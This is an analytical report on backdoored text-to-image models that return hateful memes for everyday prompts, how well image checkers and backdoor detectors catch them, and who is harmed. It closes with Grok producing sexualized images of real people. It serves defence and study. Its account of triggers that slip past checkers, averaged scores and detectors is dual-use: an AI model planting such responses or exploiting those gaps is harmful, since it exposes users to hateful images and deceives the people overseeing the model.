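| Meme | 20 images, caption names a cat | 5 images, caption resembles the meme |
|---|---|---|
| Happy Merchant | 49.375 | 41.912 |
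| Pepe the Frog | 42.136 | 41.151 |
| Porky | 40.432 | 40.471 |
| Sheeeit | 42.611 | 40.192 |

Only the Happy Merchant with the cat caption stands out. In the last row, the altered model had a slightly better FID score than the original, so no FID threshold could have flagged it without also flagging the original.

Safety scores are also averages, and most safety tests start from harmful prompts. Such a test would not reveal the planted meme unless it happened to include an ordinary request for a cat.

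### What image checkers do with hateful memes

The image checker is the first safeguard to receive anything harmful, but it can flag only the kinds of image it was built to detect. Giakoumoglou and colleagues note that many filters focus on sexual content. Wu and colleagues chose hateful memes because Stable Diffusion's built-in checker does not flag Pepe the Frog and another classifier is only 44.19% accurate on such memes.

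For Pepe, Wu and colleagues cite the checker's download page and describe no test, so this seems to be their own observation about a single meme. The 44.19% comes from *Unsafe Diffusion*, where the classifier was built to cover five categories of unsafe image, including hateful images, so a missing category can't explain the low figure. Wu and colleagues don't say how many memes it is based on.

Both facts concern tools from 2023 or earlier. Qu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Hate in Plain Sight*, tested six checkers, some newer and some older, on plain pictures of 39 hate symbols, including versions of the swastika, the Confederate flag and the Happy Merchant. They also hid the symbols in generated scenes, such as a forest or a desert, whose shapes form the symbol. The table covers five of the checkers, with counts calculated from the published rates.

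| Checker | Plain symbols flagged, of 39 | Hidden symbols flagged |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation service | 1 (2.6%) | 1.0% |
| Google SafeSearch | 6 (15.4%) | 1.8% |
| Stable Diffusion's built-in checker | 9 (23.1%) | 3.6% |
| Microsoft's moderation service | 17 (43.6%) | 0.2% |
| Q16, a research classifier | 33 (84.6%) | 24.5% |

Four of these five checkers missed more than half of the clean copies of well-known symbols, which should be among the easiest hateful images to recognize. Q16 did much better, but the table covers only hateful images, so it doesn't show how many harmless pictures Q16 would also flag. A service owner would need to know that before relying on it.

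The three people who labeled the scenes noticed the hidden symbol at first glance in 783 of 967 pictures, and the checkers missed most of those too. Qu and colleagues attribute the failure to the part of the checker that turns a picture into an embedding, because that part responds to fine detail and is mostly insensitive to the overall pattern. Blurring the picture and raising its contrast before the check improved detection considerably.

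Michael Backes and Yang Zhang both co-wrote *Unsafe Diffusion*, *Hate in Plain Sight* and the study by Wu and colleagues, so these results are less independent than they look. However, a separate team in Greece, Giakoumoglou and colleagues, got a similar result. In their tests, OpenAI's service flagged only 4.3% of the hateful images.

A service owner could easily miss this weakness when choosing a checker. Leng and colleagues had two people label 400 generated images as safe or unsafe, then compared three checkers against those labels. Stable Diffusion's built-in checker matched the labels on 59.0% of the images, the classifier from *Unsafe Diffusion* on 73.5%, and OpenAI's service on 89.2%. Based on these results, an owner would pick OpenAI's service, even though it had caught only 1 of the 39 hate symbols. An overall score depends on the mix of images in the test, and hateful images may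 have been a small part of this one.

The second of those figures is also well below the 90% that the classifier achieved in its makers' own test. Leng and colleagues cite earlier work in which detectors trained on images from older versions of Stable Diffusion did worse on images from newer ones. In *UnsafeBench* (2024), a collection of 10,000 images that people labeled for safety, the AI-generated images were noisier and more complex than the real ones, and their embeddings formed separate groups from those of the real images. A classifier trained on photographs may therefore do worse on generated images, as Giakoumoglou and colleagues also suspect.

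General vision-language models, which take in both pictures and text, are an alternative to specialized checkers. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) examined the reasons such models gave for their judgments of memes. The models tended to miss context and irony. They overreacted to particular words, failed to detect coded hate, and sometimes reached the right answer through faulty reasoning. On the hidden symbols, nine general models got at most 10.2% correct, which was worse than the best specialized checker.

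Checkers also go out of date because people keep inventing hateful symbols. Wu and colleagues give the inverted red triangle as a recent example and advise service owners to add new memes to their checkers promptly.

### The chance that a test includes the planted prompt

An owner can also test the model directly, by giving it many ordinary prompts and examining the pictures. Whether this works depends mainly on how many prompts the attack affects. If a share *f* of prompts returns the meme, and the person or program examining the pictures recognizes it with probability *r*, then a test of *n* random prompts finds it with probability

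P(found) = 1 − (1 − *f* × *r*)ⁿ

If the attack affects 1 prompt in 10,000 and the owner tests 2,000 prompts with one picture each, someone who looks at every picture and recognizes every meme has about an 18% chance (1 − 0.9999²⁰⁰⁰) of finding an affected prompt. A 95% chance would take about 30,000 prompts, or 42 hours of viewing at five seconds a picture.

A checker can examine images faster but recognizes fewer harmful ones. The middle column below treats the 44.19% from *Unsafe Diffusion* as the chance that a checker recognizes a hateful meme, and the last column uses the 4.3% for OpenAI's service. The shares of affected prompts are invented, since no study has measured them.

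| Share of prompts affected | Person who recognizes every meme | Checker that recognizes 44.19% | Checker that recognizes 4.3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | almost 100% | almost 100% | 58% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 86% | 59% | 8% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 18% | 8.5% | 0.9% |

With a person or a moderately good checker, the test misses only attacks that affect a small share of prompts. With the weakest checker, about four times in ten it would miss an attack that affects 1 prompt in 100. To detect an attack that affects 1 prompt in 10,000 with 95% confidence, the weakest checker would need about 700,000 prompts, compared with about 68,000 for the moderately good one.

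False alarms also make a planted response harder to detect. Friedrich and colleagues' models produced between 5 and 15 flagged pictures for every 1,000 safe prompts, probably in large part through classifier error. At that rate, a test of 2,000 prompts would yield 10 to 30 flagged pictures, while a planted response that affects 1 prompt in 10,000 would produce only 0.2 pictures on average. The owner would have to follow up every flag. Running each flagged prompt several more times takes little effort and helps separate the two, because a planted response should recur, while a prompt flagged through classifier error will often pass on the next try.

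Cats are one of the 80 kinds of object labeled in MSCOCO, the collection Wu and colleagues used for FID, so 2,000 random captions would almost certainly include some that mention cats. But those captions describe whole scenes, and nobody has tested whether the response planted for the cat prompt still appears when the prompt is longer.

The kippah example is closer to the hard case, because requests for a kippah are probably rare among all users but more common among Jewish ones. If the phrase made up 1 in 10,000 of all prompts but 1 in 100 of those from the targeted community, a random test would probably miss it, while members of that community would regularly get the planted response. Wu and colleagues suggest that an attacker could find suitable phrases by surveying users or searching public collections of prompts. A service owner can search the same collections and oversample prompts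 that matter to groups that hateful memes often target.

An owner does not have to choose test prompts at random. The planted response follows the meaning of a request rather than its exact wording, and Wu and colleagues found that an extra adjective hardly changed it. For Pepe the Frog, similarity to the meme was 82.47% without an adjective and between 81.31% and 83.64% with one. One prompt for each item on a long list of ordinary things would therefore cover many wordings. Such a list is practical, since Shan and colleagues prompted a model for about 2,000 concepts in their study of spillover. The list would not cover requests that name several things together.

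### The same picture, whoever asked for it

Much of the evidence that planted responses are hard to detect shows that image checkers have trouble recognizing memes. A checker that examines only the finished picture gives the same result whether a user coaxed the picture out of an unmodified model or an attacker planted it. A checker that fails to recognize a meme such as the Happy Merchant will therefore miss it in both cases. Likewise, if an altered model returns a nude for the cat prompt, a checker is as likely to stop it as if the user had asked for one.

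An automated filter's chance of catching a sexual image can be fairly good. In tests by Giakoumoglou and colleagues, Rekognition flagged 70.7% of the images that people judged sexual, although about a third of its flags were wrong. OpenAI's service flagged only 30.4%, but 98.2% of its flags were right. It flagged at most 0.2% of images made from ordinary news captions as sexual.

With so few false alarms, a flag on an ordinary prompt is informative. If an altered model always returned a nude for the cat prompt, and the service flagged each one with a probability of 30.4%, ten requests would produce at least one flag 97% of the time, compared with 2% for a normal model with a false alarm rate of 0.2%. This assumes that the checker's errors are independent. Pictures from one planted response may look alike, in which case the checker could miss them all.

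The planted response reduces the number of safeguards that can prevent harm. The filter, the model and the checker can each stop a hostile prompt from causing harm. With the targeted prompt, the filter passes the request every time and the model is very likely to draw the meme, so the outcome depends almost entirely on the checker. About 29% of sexual images get through when the checker is Rekognition, and about 96% of hateful images get through when it is OpenAI's service.

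### A picture that does not match its prompt

A planted response leaves a clue because the picture plainly doesn't match the prompt, as when someone asks for a cat and gets a caricature of a person. Passive elicitation usually leaves no such clue, since someone who asks for a hateful scene gets a picture that matches the prompt. Even a disguised prompt has an embedding close to that of the harmful request.

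Wu and colleagues measured this mismatch as a sign that their attack was working. An owner could run the same two checks, comparing the pictures with the prompt and testing whether a classifier recognizes the animal. Neither check requires a program that recognizes hateful memes, so both would also work on a symbol that nobody has added to a checker yet.

A simple version of the check compares the picture's embedding with the prompt's. In *BlackMirror*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) tried this on several kinds of backdoor. The scores of normal and planted pictures were clearly separate when the backdoor replaced the entire picture, but they overlapped when it changed only one object or the style, because most of the picture still matched the prompt. The memes replace nearly the whole picture once an attacker has used enough images, so they should be among the easier cases to detect, but Li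 and colleagues did not test Wu and colleagues' models.

The mismatch between prompt and image is a weaker clue if the targeted prompt already resembles the meme. A hateful cartoon character is less obviously out of place when the user asked for a cartoon character than when they asked for a photograph of a cat. FID also stayed closest to that of the unaltered model in these cases.

Unmodified models also make pictures that don't match the prompt, leaving out things the user asked for and adding things nobody mentioned. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, a program listed a tree that was not in the prompt. They found that treating every such mismatch as evidence of a backdoor produced too many false alarms to be practical. Accidental mismatches tend to disappear when the prompt changes slightly, but a planted one keeps coming back. Specialized detectors use this difference, and an owner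 without one can check for it by rewording a suspicious prompt and running it again.

### Users who complain

A user who asked for a cat and got a hateful picture has a reason to report it, unlike a user who set out to get one, and Wu and colleagues recommend that service owners actively collect such feedback. A rare target prompt can escape testing, but the public is more likely to enter it and expose the attack because it sends far more prompts than any tester.

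If 1 prompt in 10,000 returns the meme, a service that makes a million pictures a day will show it about 100 times a day. Even if only 1 recipient in 50 reported it, the owner would get two reports a day. A service that makes 1,000 pictures a day would show the meme once every ten days, and at the same reporting rate its owner would wait more than a year for the first report.

Reports may also be rarer than this. A user who doesn't know what a hateful meme stands for may take the image for an ordinary mistake and try again. Someone the meme attacks may leave the service without saying why. People who run a downloaded model on their own computers have no service owner to tell. Even when a user does report an image, someone has already seen it.

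Still, an owner who receives one specific report can type the same prompt, see the meme appear again and know that the fault is in the model. They can then block the prompt and its close variants at once. The attacker can't change the planted response after handing over the model, whereas someone who words prompts to get past a filter can try new wording after each block.

A proactive attack therefore gets past checks that depend on suspicious text or a suspicious user, and a narrow one also gets past averaged scores and small random tests. An image checker that recognizes the picture can still catch it, as can comparing the picture with the prompt. The description "harder to detect" fits best when the owner has not yet opened the service, tests it mainly with hostile prompts and relies on a checker that misses hateful images.

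## Backdoor detectors and what they catch

A service owner who distrusts a downloaded model can also run a backdoor detector. Most detectors check each request separately to decide whether it has triggered a planted response. Their developers tested them mainly on classic backdoors, where a trigger is added to the prompt. Whether a detector would catch a poisoned everyday phrase depends on the signal it uses.

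### Kinds of backdoor

*BackdoorDM* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of nine published backdoor attacks, grouped by their effect on the image. A trigger can make the model return one fixed image, paste a patch onto an otherwise normal one, replace one object with another, or apply a style. Lin and colleagues adapted existing attacks to produce a fifth effect, adding an object. In some of the nine, the trigger is a pattern in the starting noise instead of the text, so these attacks don't affect someone who only types prompts.

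Backdoors also differ in where they sit. The denoising network takes in the prompt through layers called cross-attention. The text encoder splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at every step the cross-attention layers compute a map for each token, showing which parts of the picture draw on it:

attention maps = softmax( *Q* *K*ᵀ / √*d* )

Here *Q* comes from the unfinished picture, *K* comes from the tokens, and *d* is the dimension of the vectors the layer compares. For each spot in the picture, softmax turns the scores into shares that add up to 1. An attacker can alter the text encoder, the cross-attention weights or the whole model. They can also put the changes in a LoRA adapter, an add-on that people download for a model they already have.

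| Backdoor | What sets it off | Part altered |
|---|---|---|
| Rickrolling | A letter from another alphabet that looks like a Latin one | Text encoder |
| BadT2I | An invisible character, or a short sentence added to the prompt | Whole model, through poisoned training data |
| VillanDiffusion | A particular word | Adapter on the denoising network |
| PaaS | A made-up token, taught with methods such as DreamBooth | Depends on the method |
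| EvilEdit | An ordinary adjective and noun together | Cross-attention weights, edited directly |
| MasqLoRA | An ordinary adjective | Adapter on the text encoder and denoising network |
| PoisonLoRA | A secret keyword or a common one | Adapter on the denoising network |
| IBA | The order of the words in a sentence | Text encoder |

*Semantic-level Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a backdoor that responds to the meaning of a prompt, so differently worded requests for the same scene all trigger it. The response that Wu and colleagues planted resembles this backdoor and EvilEdit in that its trigger consists of ordinary words and survives small changes of wording. But most of these backdoors respond only when something is added to the plain request, whereas in Wu and colleagues' case the plain request is the trigger.

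### Signals inside the network and in the pictures

T2IShield looks for attention maps that are unusually alike. In a prompt for a man near a beach, the map for "man" normally has a different shape from the map for "beach". A trigger tends to absorb the attention patterns of the other tokens, so the maps become more uniform. One version measures overall uniformity, and a second examines how the maps vary together.

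UFID needs no access to the model's internals. It makes variants of a prompt, generates a picture for each and measures how similar the pictures are. High similarity suggests a backdoor, because changing a normal prompt should change the picture, while a strong trigger keeps producing the same thing. This works well when the backdoor returns one fixed picture. BlackMirror (Li, Xu and colleagues) reports an average similarity of 0.94 for such a backdoor, compared with 0.82 for benign prompts. When the backdoor only turned dogs into cats, the average was 0.757, compared with 0.748 for benign prompts, because the cats appeared in as many different scenes as the dogs would have.

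NaviT2I hides each token of a prompt in turn and measures how much neuron activations change in the early steps of denoising. It adjusts this change for how much the token contributes to the prompt's meaning, and flags the prompt if one token has far more influence than its meaning would explain.

The developers of T2IShield later turned to how attention changes over time. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Attention Analysis for Backdoor Detection in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, watched the marker that closes every prompt, which the text encoder uses as a summary of the whole. With a normal prompt, attention to this marker changes faster than attention to the other tokens. With a triggered prompt, it changes more slowly. In the simpler version of their method, DAA, the score is

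score = Σ ( ‖ change in the closing marker's map ‖ − average ‖ change in the other tokens' maps ‖ )

summed over a few early steps, and a score below a threshold counts as a sign of a backdoor. A second version also models how the maps influence one another. Because DAA uses only the first five or six of 50 steps, it took about 0.3 to 0.4 seconds per prompt, compared with 3.2 for T2IShield and 47 for UFID, which had to make 15 pictures. However, Wang and colleagues chose DAA's threshold and time window using prompts from models with known backdoors, which a service owner may not have.

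A more recent detector, SET, from Li, Li and colleagues' *Scaling Exposes the Trigger* (2026), strengthens or weakens the attention scores by fixed factors and records how much the output of the cross-attention layers shifts. They found that the output shifts differently for triggered prompts than for benign ones. SET learns the normal range of shifts from 1,000 benign prompts and flags any prompt that falls outside it.

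They compared all of these detectors on the same five backdoors in Stable Diffusion 1.4. The table gives the area under the ROC curve as a percentage, so a perfect ranking scores 100 and random guessing scores 50. For DAA, it shows the version that models the links between maps.

| Backdoor | T2IShield (two versions) | UFID | NaviT2I | DAA | SET |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rickrolling | 99.9 and 99.9 | 37.4 | 99.9 | 96.0 | 99.6 |
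| VillanDiffusion | 73.3 and 96.1 | 99.9 | 99.5 | 82.0 | 99.6 |
| BadT2I | 72.3 and 99.8 | 28.7 | 99.9 | 97.3 | 99.9 |
| EvilEdit | 36.3 and 45.0 | 49.0 | 70.8 | 76.6 | 83.4 |
| IBA | 40.9 and 5.5 | 13.7 | 54.9 | 78.3 | 92.9 |

Except for UFID, the detectors did best on triggers that used odd characters or inserted words. They did worst on EvilEdit and IBA, whose triggers read like normal language. SET has the highest average, but good ranking doesn't guarantee accurate classification. Its accuracy on EvilEdit and IBA was about 65%, where guessing would score 50%, so its threshold was wrong for those two backdoors.

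The same detectors got very different scores in Wang and colleagues' tests, which used the same backdoors and the same version of Stable Diffusion. The second version of T2IShield scored 81.46 on IBA in those tests and 5.5 in the later comparison. UFID scored 98.32 on Rickrolling, against 37.4 in the later comparison, and DAA scored 61.26 on BadT2I, against 97.3. The two teams used different prompts, which may account for part of the gap, and an owner should not expect a published score to hold for a new model. Each team's own detector had the best average in its paper.

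### BlackMirror: comparing what the prompt asks for with what appears

BlackMirror, published in March 2026, uses only the prompt and the generated images, so someone who rents access to a model could run it too. It relies on the mismatch between prompt and image that any backdoor must create, and works in two stages.

In the first stage, a language model lists the objects that the prompt mentions. A vision-language model describes the picture several times, and BlackMirror keeps the objects that appear in at least half of the descriptions, which removes some background clutter. It then compares the two lists:

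safe objects = in the prompt and in the picture
new objects = in the picture but not in the prompt
lost objects = in the prompt but not in the picture

If a triggered request for a dog on a bed returns a cat on a bed, the model has kept the bed, added a cat and left out the dog.

Unmodified models add and omit things too, so the second stage tests whether the mismatch persists. BlackMirror removes some of the safe objects from the prompt at random, which varies the request while leaving any trigger in place. It generates *N* new pictures, five by default, and asks the vision-language model whether each one contains the suspicious object. The probability that the model assigns to "yes", *P*, gives a stability score:

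stability of a new object = (1/*N*) × Σ *P*(yes, picture *i*)
stability of a lost object = (1/*N*) × Σ ( 1 − *P*(yes, picture *i*) )

BlackMirror flags the prompt if the highest of these scores is above 0.999. It runs similar checks for pasted patches and unexpected styles in parallel. Without the second stage, false alarms averaged 93.06%.

Li, Xu and colleagues tested BlackMirror on Stable Diffusion 1.5, mixing prompts with and without triggers. UFID was the only earlier detector that also worked without access to the network.

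| Backdoor and effect | BlackMirror: caught | BlackMirror: false alarms | UFID: caught | UFID: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadT2I, dog becomes cat | 90.0% | 14.3% | 76.0% | 52.0% |
| EvilEdit, cat becomes zebra | 85.7% | 10.3% | 66.7% | 37.9% |
| PaaS, dog becomes cat | 95.7% | 0.0% | 73.9% | 51.9% |
| Rickrolling, dog becomes cat | 100% | 4.0% | 100% | 60.0% |
| VillanDiffusion, one fixed picture | 100% | 28.1% | 83.3% | 0.0% |
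| BadT2I, pasted patch | 96.0% | 16.0% | 84.0% | 60.0% |
| Rickrolling, black-and-white | 100% | 20.0% | 64.5% | 68.4% |
| BadT2I, black-and-white | 96.0% | 28.0% | 88.0% | 60.0% |
| Average | 95.4% | 15.1% | 79.6% | 48.8% |

BlackMirror caught most triggers of every kind, including the ordinary adjective and noun that activate EvilEdit. It also flagged about one benign prompt in seven. The paper's text gives a false alarm rate below 5% for object replacement, while its table lists 14.3% and 10.3%. In the same test, NaviT2I, which needs access to the model's neural network, caught fewer triggers (84.75%) but raised fewer false alarms (9.27%).

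The rates are also rough. Li, Xu and colleagues describe generating 200 prompts for each backdoor, but the percentages fit a test of about 50 prompts, 25 to 32 of them benign. With so few benign prompts, one extra false alarm moves the false-alarm rate by three or four points.

In a second set of tests with other targets, BlackMirror caught 90.06% of triggers on average, and its false alarm rate fell to 10.96%. However, it caught only 52% for a backdoor that turned motorbikes into bikes. BlackMirror uses a language model to check whether two names refer to the same thing, with instructions to accept close variants, which may be why it often matched "motorbike" with "bike". An attacker's substitute is therefore harder to catch when it resembles what the user asked for.

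### NDDL: learning what normal denoising looks like

Detectors that look for one known symptom may miss a backdoor without that symptom. *Learning Normal Diffusion Dynamics for Backdoor Defense in Text-to-Image Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, September 2026) introduces NDDL, a detector that instead models normal behavior and flags departures from it. NDDL needs full access to the model's internals and a supply of benign prompts, but no examples of backdoors.

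At each denoising step *t*, NDDL summarizes the state of the process as a list of numbers, *r*(*t*). These describe the attention maps, the unfinished picture and the noise that the network predicts. A small separate network, *G*, trains on benign prompts to predict how the list will change at the next step:

predicted *r*(*t*+1) = *r*(*t*) + *G*( *r*(*t*), *t* )

For a new prompt, NDDL compares this prediction with what happens. With *d* for the length of the list, the error at each step is

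*E*(*t*) = (1/*d*) × ‖ *r*(*t*+1) − predicted *r*(*t*+1) ‖²

NDDL averages the errors over short runs of steps and uses the highest average as the prompt's score, because averaging over the whole process could hide a brief disturbance. It flags the prompt if the score exceeds *μ* + *mσ*, where *μ* and *σ* are the mean and standard deviation of benign prompts' scores and *m* sets how strict the test is.

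Li, Liu and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to expect this to work. Suppose a trigger pushes one step off course by *δ*, and the prediction for a normal step is never wrong by more than *η*. The error is then at most *η* for a benign prompt and at least ‖*δ*‖ − *η* for a triggered one, so the two ranges can't overlap if ‖*δ*‖ is more than twice *η*. This assumes that *G* is just as accurate for the unusual states that a triggered prompt can lead to, although it trained only on benign ones.

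For each backdoor, they tested 1,000 benign prompts and 1,000 with triggers. The table shows how often each detector classified a prompt correctly.

| Backdoor | NDDL, Stable Diffusion 1.5 | NDDL, Stable Diffusion XL | NaviT2I, version 1.5 | UFID, version 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadT2I | 99.0% | 98.7% | 96.3% | 71.5% |
| EvilEdit | 98.5% | 98.5% | 94.8% | 62.5% |
| MasqLoRA | 98.2% | 98.1% | 91.3% | 68.1% |
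| Rickrolling | 98.2% | 97.3% | 88.0% | 62.0% |
| STEBA (a fixed phrase) | 96.8% | 97.2% | 79.8% | 52.7% |

NDDL's accuracy hardly depends on the kind of backdoor. STEDF, an earlier detector, was nearly as accurate on most backdoors and slightly more accurate on BadT2I, at 99.3%. Backdoors were harder to detect in newer designs of image model. In a test with Rickrolling on Stable Diffusion 3.5, NDDL classified 91.2% of prompts correctly, compared with 83.8% for NaviT2I and 42.2% for UFID, which is worse than guessing.

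The detector's accuracy comes mostly from combining signals. On BadT2I, accuracy was 63.5% with only the attention maps, 59.5% with only the unfinished picture, and 58.7% with only the predicted noise. The middle steps of denoising were the most informative, because the trigger has not had much effect yet at the start and normal pictures vary more from step to step near the end.

NDDL can also point to the trigger. It replaces each word in a suspicious prompt with neutral words such as "the" or "of" and checks how far the score falls:

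drop for a word = score of the prompt − median score with that word replaced

Words with a large drop are probably part of the trigger. NDDL identified every trigger token in 98.8% of prompts with a one-token trigger and in 89.2% of prompts with a whole-sentence trigger. Identifying specific words is far more useful than only raising an alarm, because the owner can test them by hand.

Li, Liu and colleagues did not test NDDL on IBA or on a backdoor triggered by meaning. They also did not report false alarms separately from missed triggers.

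### A backdoor keyed to meaning

Chen and colleagues measured how often four detection methods flagged their backdoor, and included an unaltered model and VillanDiffusion for comparison.

| Detection method | Unaltered model | VillanDiffusion | Backdoor keyed to meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| NaviT2I | 9.76% | 99.00% | 12.00% |
| UFID | 18.65% | 85.76% | 20.05% |
| T2IShield, first version | 11.41% | 96.70% | 25.80% |
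| T2IShield, second version | 5.39% | 68.51% | 2.00% |

The methods flagged VillanDiffusion 68.51% to 99.00% of the time, but flagged the backdoor triggered by meaning only 2.00% to 25.80% of the time. That is close to their false alarm rates of 5.39% to 18.65% on the unaltered model. Only the first version of T2IShield flagged this backdoor noticeably more often than the unaltered model, by about 14 percentage points. The margin was 2.2 points for NaviT2I and 1.4 for UFID, and the second version of T2IShield flagged the backdoor less often than the unaltered model.

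Chen and colleagues designed the backdoor, so they had an interest in it escaping detection, and they did not test BlackMirror, NDDL or DAA. But their result fits the pattern in the tests of EvilEdit and IBA. Several detectors look for a token that behaves unlike its neighbors, and a backdoor that responds to the meaning of a whole sentence may have no such token.

### Scanning an adapter without a trigger

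All the detectors so far check prompts, so they can find a backdoor only when a prompt contains the trigger. An owner deciding whether to install a model would prefer to test the model itself. *TokenScanner* (Liu and Zhang, 2026) offers such a test for adapters.

Every time a trigger appears in training, it pushes the adapter's weights in much the same direction, and these pushes add up. The finished adapter should therefore respond more strongly to the trigger than to unrelated words. TokenScanner puts each token in the text encoder's vocabulary into four simple sentences and measures the response. For the denoising network, the score of a token *w* is

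score(*w*) = median of ‖ Δ*K* *h*(*w*) ‖ × ‖ Δ*V* *h*(*w*) ‖

where *h*(*w*) is the token's embedding and Δ*K* and Δ*V* are the changes that the adapter makes to two sets of cross-attention weights. The median covers all the sentences and layers. A similar score measures how far the adapter moves each token's embedding when it alters the text encoder. TokenScanner then checks whether a few tokens stand out. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the scan takes between 0.4 and 3.4 seconds, because it generates no pictures.

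Liu and Zhang tested it on 840 backdoored adapters and 840 popular ones from public sharing sites, which they treated as benign. It caught 96.55% of the backdoored adapters and wrongly flagged 10.95% of the popular ones. The false alarm rate depends largely on the choice of threshold, which was the score that 90% of benign reference adapters fall below. A stricter threshold reduced false alarms to 5.24%, but it also reduced detection to 84.29%.

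In the most relevant result, TokenScanner caught 95.83% of PoisonLoRA adapters that used common keywords as triggers. Two detectors that judge prompts, GrainPS and NaviT2I, caught 3.33% and 1.67%, even though Liu and Zhang gave them prompts that contained the trigger. A common word that strongly affects a picture may look normal within one prompt but stand out when compared with the rest of the vocabulary.

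TokenScanner also ranks the suspicious tokens, and a real trigger token was among the top five for 99.40% of the backdoored adapters. The owner can type those words and look at the pictures, so a false alarm takes little effort to check. Many tokens similar to the trigger in meaning or spelling also set off the backdoor, which resembles the spillover around a poisoned concept.

### Why most alarms would be false

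False alarms matter more when backdoors are rare. Suppose that 1 prompt in 10,000 sets off a planted response, and that a detector catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 5% of the others. Out of a million requests, 100 would be affected, and the detector would catch 90 of them. It would also flag 49,995 of the 999,900 normal requests. Only 90 of the 50,085 alarms would be real, or about 0.2%. In general, with *f* for the share of affected prompts, *c* for the share of those that the detector catches and *a* for the rate of false alarms,

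share of alarms that are real = *f* × *c* / ( *f* × *c* + (1 − *f*) × *a* )

With BlackMirror's average rates, about 0.06% of alarms would be real, or roughly one in 1,600. For half of the alarms to be real at 90% detection, the false alarm rate would have to be about 1 in 11,000. The tests of BlackMirror and NDDL used too few benign prompts to measure a rate that low. Accuracy in a test with equal numbers of triggered and benign prompts is therefore a poor guide to how the detector would perform on live traffic. A service that refused every flagged request would also refuse 5% of its normal ones.

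An owner can learn more from the alarms by grouping them by subject. If the 100 affected requests all ask for the same thing, the detector would flag about 90 of them, compared with about 5 of every 100 requests on other subjects. That subject would stand out, though some harmless subjects might also cause frequent alarms.

Checking models takes fewer decisions than checking prompts. If 1 adapter in 100 had a backdoor, about 8% of TokenScanner's alarms would be real at the rates above, so an owner would have to check about 12 flagged adapters to find one backdoor. The ranked list of tokens would make each check quick.

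### What the detectors would do with a poisoned "cat"

None of the papers on these detectors reports a test on the models that Wu and colleagues altered, or on any model that returns a hateful meme for a plain request such as "a photo of a cat". The closest tests use ordinary words as triggers, namely EvilEdit's adjective and noun, the everyday words for a pet and a drink that set off VillanDiffusion in BlackMirror's tests, and PoisonLoRA's common keywords. In those cases, though, the rest of the prompt can still describe something else. What follows is untested inference.

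BlackMirror would probably catch a strongly planted response, such as the Happy Merchant meme returned for the cat prompt. It would list only a cat from the prompt and probably a man from the picture, so it would count the man as new and the cat as lost. Both mismatches should persist in five more pictures. Like the simpler comparisons of picture and prompt, this would work without recognizing the meme. BlackMirror's check for unexpected styles might also catch a cartoon when the user had asked for a photograph.

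However, BlackMirror's second stage would be weaker than usual, because it works by removing safe objects from the prompt and this prompt would have none. It would only repeat the same request with new noise, so anything harmless that the model always adds to pictures of cats could also raise an alarm. A longer prompt that mentioned a sofa and a lamp would give it objects to remove, provided that they still appeared in the picture.

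BlackMirror could miss a weakly planted response. After training on five images of Pepe the Frog, Wu and colleagues' model still drew some real cats. If even one of BlackMirror's five new pictures clearly showed a cat and no frog, the stability scores for the missing cat and the added frog would be about 0.8, below the threshold of 0.999. BlackMirror might also miss a meme of a cartoon character when the targeted prompt asked for a similar character, just as it often missed bikes drawn in place of motorbikes.

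BlackMirror takes about 25 seconds per prompt on two consumer graphics cards, which is slow for live requests but practical for testing a model in advance. Checking one prompt for each of 2,000 ordinary concepts would take about 14 hours. At its average false alarm rate, it would wrongly flag about 300 of them, and a person could look at one picture for each in under half an hour. This review would catch only memes that the person recognizes or finds plainly out of place.

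NDDL and SET have a different weakness here because they learn what is normal by running benign prompts through the suspect model itself. This is safe with a classic backdoor, since benign prompts don't contain the trigger. But when the trigger is an everyday request, the owner's benign prompts may include it, and the detector would learn the planted response as normal. A few cat prompts among a thousand might make little difference, but spillover to dogs and other subjects would affect more of the prompts. The owner could avoid this by learning what is normal from a trusted copy of the original model, if one is available, though legitimate fine-tuning would then also look abnormal.

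TokenScanner might do better, because every poisoned image in Wu and colleagues' basic attack had a caption naming the same animal, and frequent repetition makes a token stand out. But they distributed the attack as a complete model, so an owner would first have to know the original model and subtract its weights. A high score for "cat" would also be normal in a model that someone had fine-tuned on pictures of their own cat, and the owner would have to generate a few pictures to tell it from a poisoned one.

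## Who is harmed, and what has happened outside the laboratory

The effort a service owner should put into finding planted responses depends on who is harmed when one goes undetected and whether anyone has planted one outside a laboratory.

### Whom the image hurts

In passive elicitation, the user usually wants the harmful image, and the victim is the person it shows or the people who see it. In proactive elicitation, the user is the victim. Wu and colleagues write that passively elicited images do harm only when somebody spreads them, while proactively elicited images harm the user directly.

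Their point about spreading applies to a hateful meme, which offends nobody until others see it. It applies less well to sexual images of real people, since many people would object to anyone making such an image of them, even if nobody else saw it.

In the kippah example, a Jewish user innocently asks for an image of the head covering and gets an antisemitic meme. Wu and colleagues chose not to test that pairing, but in their conference slides they call the experience emotionally distressing and argue that it reinforces discrimination. No members of the communities that the memes attack took part in the study, so they did not measure this distress, though it is reasonable to expect it.

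The service owner is harmed too. A user who asks for a head covering and gets a caricature will probably blame the service, although its owner may know nothing about the alteration. In passive elicitation, the user gets the image they wanted, and the owner's trouble comes from victims, regulators and the press. Those victims may never have used the service and often can't tell the owner which prompt produced the image, whereas the victim of a planted response typed the prompt themselves.

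The user of an altered model isn't always a victim. Wu and colleagues also imagine a far-right user who types "toad" to get Pepe the Frog. That user wants the picture, so the harm falls on whoever sees it next, as in passive elicitation.

### Sexualized images made with Grok

The best-documented recent case of large-scale passive misuse began on X in the last days of 2025. Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's companies, has a public account there, and users could ask it to alter a photo and post the result publicly. Many users asked for sexualized versions of photos of real women, and some did the same with photos of children. Grok was editing photos rather than generating images from text alone, but the harm still came from users' requests, not from a planted response.

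Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) counted the images for The New York Times in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*. Demand jumped on December 31, when Musk shared images of this kind, including one of himself. Between then and January 8, Grok made more than 4.4 million images, about 14 times as many as in the nine days before.

Not all of these were sexualized, and three groups estimated the share that were, each using its own definition. The AI Forensics figures come from Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok* (2026).

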